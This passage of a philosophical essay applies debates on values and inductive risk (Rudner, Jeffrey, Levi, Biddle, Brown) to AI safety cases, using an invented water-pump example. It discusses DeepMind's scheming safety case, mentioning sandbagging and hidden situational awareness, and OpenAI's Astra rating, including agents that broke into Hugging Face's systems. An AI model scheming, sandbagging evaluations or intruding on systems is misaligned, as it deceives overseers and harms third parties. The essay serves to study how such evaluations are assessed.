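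Biddle builds his answer on this concession. Toxicologists who accept the threshold model might put simplicity first while their opponents put problem-solving first, with each side interpreting its preferred value in its own way. One can then ask why each side chose to interpret and weight epistemic values as it did. If epistemic values alone could justify one choice over the other, they would settle the dispute, and Mitchell has agreed that in general they can't. Something else must therefore explain the choice, and anything else is a contextual factor. In a later lecture, Douglas similarly concludes that epistemic values "cannot decisively guide inference".

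The same thing could happen with the 300 trials, with two assessors relying on different but respectable epistemic values. One who values simplicity may accept that the model lacks the ability, because that one fact explains every failure, while one who gives more weight to scope may prefer the hypothesis of a hidden ability, because it would also explain why earlier models did things after release that their testers had not seen.

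Perhaps neither has to justify the preference, since inquiry has to start somewhere. Biddle accepts that scientists need not always provide foundations for their standards. But choosing standards is part of appraising a hypothesis, so the ideal requires scientists to be able to keep contextual factors out of that choice too.

This answer succeeds against purity but proves less about values, because a contextual factor need not be a value. For example, an assessor may like simple explanations only because their old supervisor did. Biddle accepts that, on Mitchell's account, scientists can keep moral and political values out even when the evidence leaves the question open. So he has not shown that an assessor's view of the launch must affect what they conclude about the pumps.

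The distinction matters because different remedies work for different influences. If an assessor's conclusion depends on a habit from their training, a colleague with different training will probably notice, but if it depends on a wish to see the product released, a colleague at the same company may well share that wish.

### Reporting that a claim is "not shown"

Mitchell's defenders can still save the ideal if scientists suspend judgement until every interpretation and weighting of epistemic values favours the same hypothesis. Biddle agrees that this would work, but thinks the drawbacks would be too great. Scientists accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun, and later Newton's mechanics, well before the evidence was decisive. Under strict agnosticism, these would be failures of method. Strict agnosticism might also slow science down, because scientists often have to commit to a theory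 to get through its early difficulties, and without that commitment they might never collect the decisive evidence.

These drawbacks of agnosticism are much smaller for someone assessing a safety case. The assessor is not trying to develop a theory over decades, and the Nimrod safety case went wrong through early commitment to the view that the aircraft was safe. Agnosticism is also useful to the board. Since the developer has the burden of proof, an assessor who writes that the 300 trials do not show inability has told the board that the developer has not yet made its case. The assessor can write this without comparing lives with revenue.

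The people who put the burden of proof on developers had already made a comparison of that kind, though, when they judged it better to delay some harmless systems than to release some dangerous ones. The assessor can apply the rule without sharing that judgement, but the effect of a "not shown" finding depends on the judgement and on what is already happening. Biddle's examples include a drug that is already on the market, where suspending judgement leaves patients taking it. Similarly, if a company's staff already use an AI model, a report that its safety is "not shown" changes nothing until somebody withdraws the model.

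The answer has greater drawbacks if assessors use it every time. Reasonable people can weigh almost any evidence about a frontier model differently, so a strict assessor would hardly ever accept an inability claim. The board would then get the same answer about a model that one team had tested for a week as about one that ten teams had tested for a year. Brown also notes that people may take a refusal to accept or reject a claim as a sign that the claim is much more doubtful than it is. Assessors could avoid some of these problems by reporting how probable the claim is, as Richard Jeffrey proposed in reply to Rudner.

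The board also still needs a view about real utilities, and if the assessor declines to interpret the trials, people who know less about testing will do it. Douglas similarly thinks it would be a disaster to leave policy-makers to interpret temperature data without climatologists. An assessor can probably keep value judgements out of their own appraisal by saying "not shown", but the company will still have to appraise the hypothesis, and will probably do it less well.

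### Evidence that may be wrong

In the arguments so far, evidence comes first, and the dispute is about what may settle the questions it leaves open. Brown thinks critics of purity concede too much by arguing this way, because they accept what he calls the "lexical priority" of evidence over values, under which evidence overrides values whenever the two conflict. This rule is meant to prevent wishful thinking, since wanting a model to be safe does not make it safe.

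Brown has two objections to the rule. One is that evidence can be unreliable, unrepresentative or irrelevant, and people may take a long time to find out why. For example, Copernicus's supporters were right to keep his theory that the Earth moves round the Sun, even though for a long time astronomers could not detect the yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions that it predicted. His other objection is that the rule treats value judgements as bare preferences. People can adopt them for good reasons, he argues, and can partly test them by finding out what it is like to live by them. If good reasons for a theory can sometimes justify rejecting evidence that seems to contradict it, good reasons for a value judgement should sometimes be able to do so too.

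Instead of lexical priority, Brown proposes that inquirers treat evidence, theories and values as all open to revision and make them fit together. To guard against wishful thinking, they must remain open to surprise and solve the problem that prompted the inquiry.

The point about bad evidence is right, and METR's trouble with cheating runs is a recent example. Applying the point about values in a safety case would be risky. A developer might sincerely and reasonably judge that its model would save many lives, and then cite this as a reason to disregard a trial in which the model stopped the pumps. Brown could reply that disregarding the trial does nothing to solve the problem of whether the model is safe, but the developer would often be the one to judge whether that problem had been solved. Under a more modest rule, high stakes could be a reason to recheck evidence, but only a fault in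 the evidence could be a reason to reject it. This rule would keep much of what is useful in Brown's proposal.

### DeepMind's case about scheming

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which is when an AI model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The case concerned the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case as outsiders in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind.

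As the reviewers describe it, DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its own deployment and being able to use them. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both, based on proxy tasks, which are simplified stand-ins for what a scheming model would have to do. The model generally did worse than people on the five stealth tasks and mostly failed the eleven situational awareness tasks.

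The reviewers asked whether each result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They graded the support in words rather than numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that the model did not reliably show these abilities on these tasks, but only weak support for the claims that mattered to the argument, that the model lacked the stealth and awareness it would need in real use.

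The results could be read in several other ways. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks depended on noticing the same kind of obstacle, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model that understood its situation might still fail them because it gave up easily or used tools clumsily. Most of the tests lasted one session, but a model with a memory might become aware of its situation gradually over many sessions. Only two of the five stealth tasks meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. Poor planning could explain failure on another, and the reviewers read the remaining two as weak evidence against the claim. Failures on either set of tasks could also result from poor elicitation or from "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it can.

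All of these open points are evidential. Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was sandbagging is a question of fact, however much or little anyone cares about the answer. The reviewers asked for evidence that would help to settle such questions:

- tests of the whole system that staff would use, including its memory and tools
- a wider range of tasks
- an argument that failing the tasks is informative about real use
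- an account of what DeepMind had done to detect sandbagging.

They also pointed out that behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but does not act on it. Behavioural evidence alone might never settle this question. Researchers may be able to settle it by also studying what happens inside a model, which the reviewers criticised DeepMind for not doing.

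The reviewers did part of what Brown recommends by not treating the test results as fixed. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of those who wrote the case. That stance reflects a concern for safety and gave them a reason to look again at the eleven tests, but they counted the eleven as three because of a fact about the tests.

The meaning of "severe harm", by contrast, depended on values, because no test of Gemini could show which threshold is right. DeepMind's safety case did not define the term. According to the reviewers, the company said in another paper that the threshold was for society to decide. The reviewers replied that, since society has reached no consensus, DeepMind has to state what scale of harm its case covers. For their own work they chose losses above a billion dollars, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, from a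 single incident. They drew on two sources with different thresholds. As they report, a New York law applies when more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, while the "severe" level on a British government scale starts at 101 deaths.

The choice of threshold for severe harm also affected what counted as evidence. DeepMind had assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm. The reviewers challenged this assumption with two accidents, neither of which required stealth. In 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code and lost over $460 million. But the Knight Capital loss is less than half of the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, so it was not a severe harm by that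 standard. With a threshold of $400 million, it would be a counterexample to DeepMind's assumption.

A defender of purity could accept this, because once somebody has fixed the definition, whether an accident meets it is a matter of fact, and Menon and Stegenga's version of the ideal allows words with moral content. The two accidents count against DeepMind's top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". They count less against the narrower claim about scheming that most of DeepMind's text defends, because a model that meant to cause harm would have more to hide than an engineer who made a mistake.

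Some open points involved both evidence and values. DeepMind had listed many of the doubts about its tests and oversight but still expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that it considered the remaining risk acceptable. They asked for an estimate of that risk, which is a matter of evidence, and for the reasons it was acceptable, which depend on values. The pass marks for the tests, which DeepMind called "somewhat arbitrary", also raise both kinds of question, because setting them requires an estimate of how well a dangerous model would be likely to score and a judgement about how great a chance of missing such a model is tolerable.

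The reviewers tried to show only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion in the strong form it had stated, not that the model would cause severe harm. They could easily leave the question of harm open because no decision depended on their answer. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research, though the company cited it in the document describing the model. DeepMind had limited the case to Gemini 2.5 Pro and immediate successors within four months. The review appeared eleven months after the case, so whoever approved the model's use in 2025 had to do so without the review.

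## How much evidence is enough

More testing could have settled many of the open questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a developer that kept testing until no doubt remained would never release anything. Someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough, and Rudner argued in 1953 that the decision requires a value judgement. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

### Rudner's argument

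Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by rejecting some easier arguments for his own conclusion, such as that scientists' values guide their choice of problems. Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist would have to make value judgements, because scientific method requires them. His argument has four premises:

1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
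2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgements as scientists, not only as parents or citizens. He compares two quality control hypotheses, that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We would want to be much surer about the drug, because a mistake could kill people. Rudner also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

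Rudner finds the same choice in ordinary statistics. A researcher who tests at the 5% significance level accepts that, when there is no real effect, the test will report an effect about one time in twenty. He quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

Rudner did not claim that scientists consciously think about harm when they accept a hypothesis. He left that question to psychologists and sociologists. An assessor who has never thought about the water supply is therefore not a counterexample to his argument. An assessor who writes "the model cannot do this" has treated some chance of error as small enough, whether or not they noticed. Rudner thought scientists would be more objective if they stated such judgements openly.

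Critics have mostly attacked the first and last premises. Richard Jeffrey denied that scientists accept hypotheses at all, and Levi denied that the standard for accepting them has to depend on ethics.

### The costs of two mistakes

Rudner gave no formula for how much evidence to require, but comparing expected costs produces one. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model can take over the utility's pumps. Let R be the cost of a wrong release, in which the board releases a model that has the ability. Let W be the cost of a wrong refusal, in which the board holds back a model that lacks it. Count a correct decision as costing nothing. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of pR, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Release has the lower expected cost when

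pR < (1 − p)W, or equivalently p < W/(R + W).

R is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that release leads to that damage, because an attacker might never get hold of a model with the ability. W includes both lost revenue and the protection that engineers might have given the same pumps by using the model.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of R to W. If a wrong release is 4 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. At 19:1 it is 5%, and at 99:1 it is 1%.

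The two assessors in the invented example began at 10% and 40%. By Bayes' rule, the 300 failures lower the first figure to (0.1 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2.2%, and the second to about 11.8%. At 4:1, both figures are low enough for release. At 19:1, only the 2.2% figure is, and at 99:1, neither is.

The same calculation shows how much testing would be enough, if we again assume that each further team of testers has an independent 0.2 chance of missing a real ability.

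| R:W | Release if p is below | Teams that must find nothing, starting from 10% | Teams that must find nothing, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | 20% | none | 1 |
| 19:1 | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| 99:1 | 1% | 2 | 3 |

The assessors could try to resolve their disagreement about the starting figure by comparing what they know about similar models. Evidence also helps estimate parts of the ratio, such as how many people would lose their water. But no number of trials could show how to weigh that loss against the good the model would have done without the delay.

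The formula covers only release and refusal, but the board could also pay for more evidence. With the more worried assessor's 11.8% and a ratio of 19:1, refusing now has an expected cost of 0.88W, where W is the cost of a wrong refusal. The board could instead hire a second team and release the model only if that team also finds nothing. The expected cost would then fall to 0.45W, because the board would be wrong only if both teams had missed a real ability. Hiring the second team makes sense if the fee and the delay together cost less than about 0.43W. So the decision to stop testing also depends on the costs of mistakes, even if the person who makes it never writes those costs down.

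### Who has to prove what

Suppose one regulator allows a release only if the assessor is at least 95% sure that the model lacks the ability, and another allows it unless the assessor is at least 95% sure that the model has the ability. Both demand the same confidence, but if p is 11.8%, as the more worried assessor estimates, the first would block the release and the second would allow it. They would disagree about every model for which p was between 5% and 95%.

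Under the formula, demanding proof of safety implies a judgement that a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, while demanding proof of danger implies that it is only a nineteenth as bad. The two ratios differ by a factor of 361, although each regulator could truthfully claim to apply a 95% standard.

Regulators may have other reasons for putting the burden of proof on developers. A developer has the model and the staff who know it best, so it can usually investigate more easily than anyone else. If outsiders had to prove danger, a developer could protect its launch by not looking for evidence of it.

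OpenAI used the cautious default for its Astra model on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

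The evaluations were preliminary, and OpenAI gave no probability. It still paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model for risky actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework also required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

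Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes substantial costs and delays to research from these precautions, and an estimated 20% increase in the computing needed to run the models under monitoring. OpenAI was responding partly to the finding about Astra and partly to an earlier incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

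By 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI was ready to make the positive claim, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks that exploit known flaws. Since it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on this too, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

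If the framework had required proof that Astra was Critical, the August evaluations would not have triggered these precautions, and OpenAI could have continued without them for another 25 days. The later evidence supported OpenAI's suspicion, but the precautions could have been reasonable even if Astra had turned out to be weaker, because whether they were justified depended on what OpenAI knew in August and how bad each mistake would have been.

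OpenAI's standard of evidence for saying it "cannot rule out" an ability is less clear. Tests can rarely exclude an ability completely, yet OpenAI rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as High, the level below Critical. It must have judged the remaining doubt about Sol too small to matter and the doubt about Astra large enough to matter. Without a probability or a stated threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the ratings differed entirely because of the evidence or partly because of how cautious the company was.

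The decision to release Astra required a similar judgement. OpenAI concluded that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests of attempts to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had added further layers of protection behind the refusals. Such tests can measure how well the safeguards work, but they can't establish whether the safeguards are sufficient, because that also depends on the downsides of being too strict. OpenAI acknowledged that its extra checks could sometimes block legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

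### A stopping rule based on doubts

The Assurance 2.0 method seems to offer a way to decide when there is enough evidence without comparing costs. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires the justification for deploying a system to be "indefeasible", meaning that developers have considered and answered doubts so thoroughly that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. The earlier *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires a comprehensive search for defeaters, which developers answer much as they do in Hawkins's method. It also suggests writing a rival case for the opposite of the top claim.

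Suppose someone doubts whether the testers recorded the right start time for trial 212. Correcting the time would not affect what the trials show about the model, so the assessor can ignore the doubt without thinking about the water supply. A doubt about the shared prompts and tools could change the conclusion, so the developer has to answer it. In this respect the method is better than demanding 95% confidence, because it shows which further work would be useful.

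It still needs a way to decide when evidence supports a claim strongly enough. Bloomfield and Rushby use "confirmation measures" to express the weight of evidence. One of them, which they trace to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War, is

log [P(E | C)/P(E | not C)],

where C is the claim and E the evidence. For the claim that the model cannot take over the pumps, the ratio inside the brackets is 1/0.2, or 5, whichever assessor calculates it. A second independent team that found nothing would raise it to 25.

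This comes close to a purely epistemic measure of what the trials show. But Bloomfield and Rushby also require the weight to exceed a threshold, and the measure does not determine whether 5 or 25 is enough. They advise against treating the numbers as a rigid test and leave the decision to human judgement. They also allow that developers of less critical systems may accept less confidence in return for less effort, which is much the same as Rudner's point about drugs and belt buckles.

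The definition of indefeasibility also depends indirectly on how bad each kind of mistake would be, because it concerns doubts that could change the decision to deploy. If the only remaining doubt is a 2% chance that the model has the ability, it would not change the decision of a board that considers wrongly deploying the model 19 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, but it would if the board's ratio were 99:1. The same case would therefore be indefeasible for one board and not for the other. Bloomfield and Rushby could avoid this by requiring only that no doubt would change the assessor's judgement of the claim. But the assessor would then need some other standard for accepting the claim, and would again face Rudner's question of how much evidence is enough.

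The authors also prefer showing that a system is safe to showing that it is not unsafe, which fits with placing the burden of proof on the developer. They admit that this is difficult because nobody can be sure of having identified every hazard. In practice, the argument is often that nobody knows of any circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

#### Residual doubts

Some defeaters remain when the safety case is finished. Bloomfield and Rushby call these residual doubts. They give the example of a system that can withstand two simultaneous faults, which is probably enough for any mission, although three could still occur.

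They show that the chance that the top claim is false is no greater than the sum of three probabilities, which come from doubts about:

- whether the sub-claims leave something out
- whether the evidence is reliable
- whether the reasoning between claims has enough justification.

If these were 1%, 0.5% and 0.5% in the water utility case, the chance that the claim was false would be at most 2%. So far, the calculation involves no judgement about harm.

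Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the likelihood of each doubt by its consequences to get a risk, then compare the risk with a threshold. If the risk is above the threshold, the doubt is "significant" and the developer must remove or reduce it. A "minor" doubt is below the threshold, but many minor doubts could exceed it together, so someone has to keep track of their total risk. "Negligible" doubts stay below it even in combination. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby want experts to estimate the risks and set the threshold as best they can.

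Deciding whether a doubt is negligible involves a value judgement. A 1% doubt might be negligible if the worst outcome were an hour without pumps, but significant if a city could lose clean water for a month, even if the evidence for the doubt were the same. Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument "sound" only after human evaluators attest that its residual doubts are negligible, so soundness in their sense depends on how much harm the evaluators are prepared to risk, as well as on the evidence and the reasoning.

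Someone who wants to keep value judgements out of evidence assessment could divide the work differently. Assessors could estimate the likelihood of each doubt and the number of people it might affect, which are factual matters, and a regulator could set the threshold in advance. The method is compatible with this, and it calls for people to make judgements about residual doubts consciously and record them. That makes the value judgement easier to find and challenge, but deciding when the safety case is good enough still requires one.

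Frontier AI adds doubts that a developer may be unable to estimate well. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to AI models and adds a category of "contextual doubt" about conditions outside the developer's control. One example would be how well real water utilities protect their pumps. The paper suggests monitoring after deployment as one way to manage such doubts, but monitoring helps only if the developer can respond before serious harm occurs.

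### Fixed standards of evidence

Levi's *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960), a reply to Rudner, separates belief from action, much as Mitchell does. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) explain in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that Levi found that Rudner's argument tacitly assumes that accepting a hypothesis as true is the same as choosing to act on it for some purpose. If the two are different, scientists can set a standard for acceptance without considering the consequences of acting.

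A fixed standard of evidence would have advantages in a safety case. If assessors always wrote "the model cannot do this" when they were at least 95% sure, whether the claim concerned water pumps or cheating at chess, a board would know what the sentence meant and could compare reports on different models. If the board thought that wrongly releasing a model was 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing to release it, it could ask for more evidence.

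The board can do this only if it knows the standard. A board that took "cannot" to mean near certainty might release a model with a 4% chance of having the ability, although by its own values it would refuse any chance above 1%. Somebody still has to set the standard at 95% rather than 90% or 99%. Rudner would reply that whoever fixes the standard is merely making the same value judgement for every case at once.

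Uygun Tunç and Tunç think that scientists can use epistemic reasons to decide how much evidence to require. Particle physicists demand much stronger evidence than psychologists, which critics take as a sign that each field's standards reflect outside concerns. Uygun Tunç and Tunç attribute the difference to factors such as typical sample sizes and the proportion of each field's hypotheses that are true. They also point out that economists and psychologists with opposed politics use the same 5% significance level. A shared standard lets researchers compare and combine their results, which would be much harder if everyone adjusted it to the stakes of their own study.

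They are right that a good standard should take account of such facts. In the invented example, the assessor who started at 40% needed one more team than the assessor who started at 10%, whatever the consequences of a mistake. But for the same starting figure, the number of teams needed also rose with the ratio of R to W, and their explanation does not account for that.

*Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), a later version of their paper, defends value-freedom as a way for a community to control its errors over the long run. On this view, a conclusion is justified if it comes from a reliable procedure, even though the procedure will sometimes go wrong. If assessors accept a hundred inability claims that each have a 5% chance of being false, about five will be false. That may be reliable enough if the claims are about chess, but probably not if each false claim could lead to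 a city losing its water. So assessors who look at the long run still need to ask how bad the errors are.

They also doubt that values would make a threshold any less arbitrary. In their example, researchers studying a drug that may cause breast cancer move the significance level from 0.05 to 0.09 because they think it worse to miss the danger than to raise a false alarm. The researchers still cannot explain why 0.0899 should count as knowing that the drug is harmful and 0.0901 should not. This is a serious problem for a theory of knowledge, but it matters less for a decision. At 19:1, the expected losses from release and refusal are almost equal when p is 4.9% or 5.1%, so it makes little difference if the board ends up on the wrong side of the threshold.

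Uygun Tunç and Tunç also worry that nothing would limit how far values could move the threshold. A company could demand so little evidence that almost any claim would pass, while an opponent could demand so much that none would. They argue that if scientists prevent this with an epistemic limit, they have returned to the value-free ideal.

The cost formula sets a different kind of limit. To justify a 50% threshold, a company would have to claim that releasing a dangerous model was no worse than holding back a harmless one, and few people would believe that. But a company could still choose a less obviously absurd cost ratio that happens to suit it.

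Hoyningen-Huene (2023) argues in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk* that value judgements about error do not threaten objectivity, because they do not lower the thresholds that science requires. For safety cases, this suggests a rule that high stakes may raise the standard of evidence but a launch date or expected revenue may never lower it. The rule would guard against the abuse people worry about most. But it is not neutral, because it protects the public from wrong releases without helping those harmed by wrong refusals.

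### Who should weigh the consequences

Even if someone has to weigh the consequences of error, assessors may not be the right people to do it. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* (2025) supports using science to improve society, but argues that Rudner's followers give individual scientists the wrong job, because scientists are badly placed to work out what social decision is at issue or to assess all its consequences. An expert in attacks on industrial computers may know how a model could stop a pump without knowing how many hospitals depend on that pump, or what the public would lose if the model were delayed.

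The paper also warns that decisions may become skewed if both scientists and policy makers take the consequences into account. For example, an assessor might think there is a 2.2% chance that a model has the ability but report 10% to be on the safe side. The board, whose 5% threshold already allows for the seriousness of an attack, would then refuse to approve the model, though it would have approved it at 2.2%. The decision would be more cautious than either intended because both had allowed for the consequences.

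This is a good reason for assessors not to shade their estimates, but a weaker reason for them to ignore consequences altogether, because they may have to choose which verdict to write. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers cannot in practice avoid value judgements because of how they must communicate their results. A safety case assessor is more like such an adviser than like a scientist who writes for colleagues and can often wait for more data. If the form has only "able" and "unable" boxes, an assessor whose estimate is 11.8% has to decide which mistake to risk. The board could reduce the problem by telling the assessor what threshold to use.

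An assessor who used the board's threshold might still satisfy some versions of the value-free ideal. De Melo-Martín and Intemann point out in *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* (2022) that Rudner and his opponents both assume that contextual values have no proper role in determining what the evidence is. They conclude that his argument does not obviously undermine the ideal. Douglas shares the assumption, since she lets values help set the standard of proof but not serve as evidence.

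In the cost formula, doubling R lowers the threshold for release but leaves p unchanged. If the value-free ideal concerns only how strongly the evidence supports a claim, Rudner has not refuted it. Biddle's version of the ideal is broader. It keeps contextual factors out of the whole appraisal of a hypothesis, which includes accepting "the model cannot do this". Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, holds that the argument does not completely refute value-freedom but does show that even a perfect scientist should sometimes use non-epistemic values. Rudner's argument seems to succeed for an assessor who must deliver a verdict, but it has much less force against one who estimates p and lets the board choose the threshold.

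## Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

### Jeffrey's proposal

The idea that an assessor should estimate p and leave the threshold to the board goes back to Jeffrey's (1956) reply to Rudner, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Jeffrey agreed that anyone who accepts or rejects hypotheses has to make value judgements, and concluded that scientists should do neither. He proposed that they instead report how probable each hypothesis is on the present evidence, and that whoever has to act combine that probability with the values at stake.

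His main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Scientists test a sample and find no active virus, which makes it probable that the whole batch is safe. Whether it is probable enough to accept depends on what the vaccine is for, which the scientists can't learn from the hypothesis. A physician about to inoculate a child should want to be surer than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey, so if the scientists accept or reject the hypothesis once for everybody, they will be wrong for one of the two. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. If the scientists report the probability instead, the physician and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough.

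Safety cases have several readers too. The board is deciding whether to release the model to the public, the company's staff may want to use it only on their own computers, and a water company may want it to look for flaws in its own network. A mistake would have different consequences for each of them, so no single standard for writing "the model cannot take over the pumps" suits them all, but each can use a figure of 2.2%. This seems a better argument for reporting probabilities than the wish to keep values out of science, because it should also persuade people who don't object to values in science.

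Jeffrey was not fully satisfied with his own proposal. It needs a theory of how evidence fixes the probability of a hypothesis, and he did not think anyone had an adequate one. Even with such a theory, the proposal would be hard to apply. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities. This difference from ordinary science hardly matters for safety cases, since engineers in several industries already report probabilities of failure. The lack of an adequate theory is a serious problem, as the two assessors in the invented example show.

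### Two assessors and one threshold

By Bayes' theorem, the 300 failures lowered the first assessor's figure from 10% to about 2.2% and the second's from 40% to about 11.8%. If the board's threshold is 5%, it would approve release on the first figure but not on the second. The assessors read the same report, accepted the same 0.2 and left the costs to the board, as Jeffrey recommends, but the decision still depends on which of them the company hired. A developer that knew its assessors' habits could hire the one likely to start from a lower probability, and its commercial interests would then influence the result even though neither assessor considered them.

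The trials cut both assessors' odds that the model has the ability by a factor of five, from 1:9 to 1:45 for the first assessor and from 2:3 to 2:15 for the second. The second assessor's odds were six times the first's before the trials and still are afterwards. Further evidence that they interpret in the same way would never remove that factor of six, though the difference would stop mattering once both figures were well below the threshold.

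An assessor could therefore report the factor of five separately from their own starting figure. A board with a 5% threshold could then work out that it should release the model only if the chance that it had the ability was below about 21% before testing. The board would know to ask the assessors whether the starting chance was below that figure, although the calculation does not settle who was right.

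### What further trials can show

Running more trials might bring the assessors' estimates closer together. If the trials are independent and the model succeeds in each with probability q, the chance of no successes in 300 trials is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 1%, so 300 failures in a row give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. With 3,000 failures in a row, the bound would be about 0.1%.

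The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. It says little about a fault that all the trials share, such as a prompt that never mentions a tool the model would need. Suppose that the 0.2 is the chance of a fault so bad that an able model would never succeed, and that without such a fault an able model would succeed in 5% of trials. The chance that n trials all miss the ability is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ.

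After 30 trials the chance of a miss is about 0.37, and the first assessor's probability that the model is dangerous has fallen from 10% to about 4%. After 100 trials the chance of a miss is just over 0.2 and the assessor's probability is about 2.2%, and it is still about that after 3,000. A board that saw only the upper bound of 0.1% might mistake it for the chance that the model is dangerous, which the more worried assessor would still put at 11.8%.

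The developer would learn more by checking the 0.2. It could give the same testers 20 models known to have a similar ability and count how many they miss. If they missed four, there would be some evidence for the 0.2. Without such a check, the 0.2 is as much a matter of judgement as the 10% and the 40%.

### Whether a probability is itself a verdict

Rudner had already considered the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities, and he thought they would still have to make value judgements. He argued that determining that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is p. If accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, so does accepting this one.

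Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. His answer has some force, because people can be fairly confident that it will rain without first accepting a hypothesis about how confident they are. But an assessor has to write something down. "2.2%" is a claim about what the evidence supports, and the assessor could have spent another month looking for ways the trials might be misleading before making it.

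How much this matters depends on the size of the possible error. If the assessor writes 2.2% and another month's work would have given 2.6%, a board with a 5% threshold will release the model either way. If the assessor writes 4.8% and the better figure is 5.2%, the board will wrongly release the model, but it loses very little because the risk is so close to the threshold. Small errors in a probability therefore do little harm, but large ones can do a great deal, for instance when the assessor has overlooked a fault that all the trials share. Because of the regress, the assessor must still make a value judgement about how hard to look for such errors, but this is a much smaller judgement than whether the model is safe enough.

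MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends Jeffrey by arguing that uncertainty about a probability can be incorporated into the probability itself. If the assessor thinks the chance of missing the ability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the overall chance of missing it is 0.2, and the probability that the ability is present is still 2.2%. Assessors can also tell the board how much they expect new data to change their figure. In the invented example, the figure would fall from 2.2% to about 0.4% if a second independent team found nothing, and rise to 100% after a single genuine success.

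Steele focuses more on how advisers communicate. She generalises Rudner's assumption about the form their results must take, so her argument doesn't depend on them declaring a hypothesis true. She also distinguishes private decisions from public ones. An assessor can privately hold a vague or complicated opinion, but has to convert it into some public form before anyone else can use it.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses a fixed vocabulary to report probabilities. "Very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10%, and "extremely unlikely" a chance of at most 5%. The panel often adds a separate statement of confidence. In 2013, for example, it said with high confidence that the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air was extremely unlikely to be less than 1°C.

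Suppose the water utility assessor had to use those words and thought the chance of the ability was between 3% and 7%. "Extremely unlikely" might reassure the board too much, and "very unlikely" might alarm it too much. The evidence doesn't settle which phrase to use, so the assessor has to consider which mistake would be worse. If the assessor could answer "3% to 7%", most of this problem would disappear. Steele's point is therefore most troublesome where a few categories have been fixed in advance, as with OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

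### Where the starting figures come from

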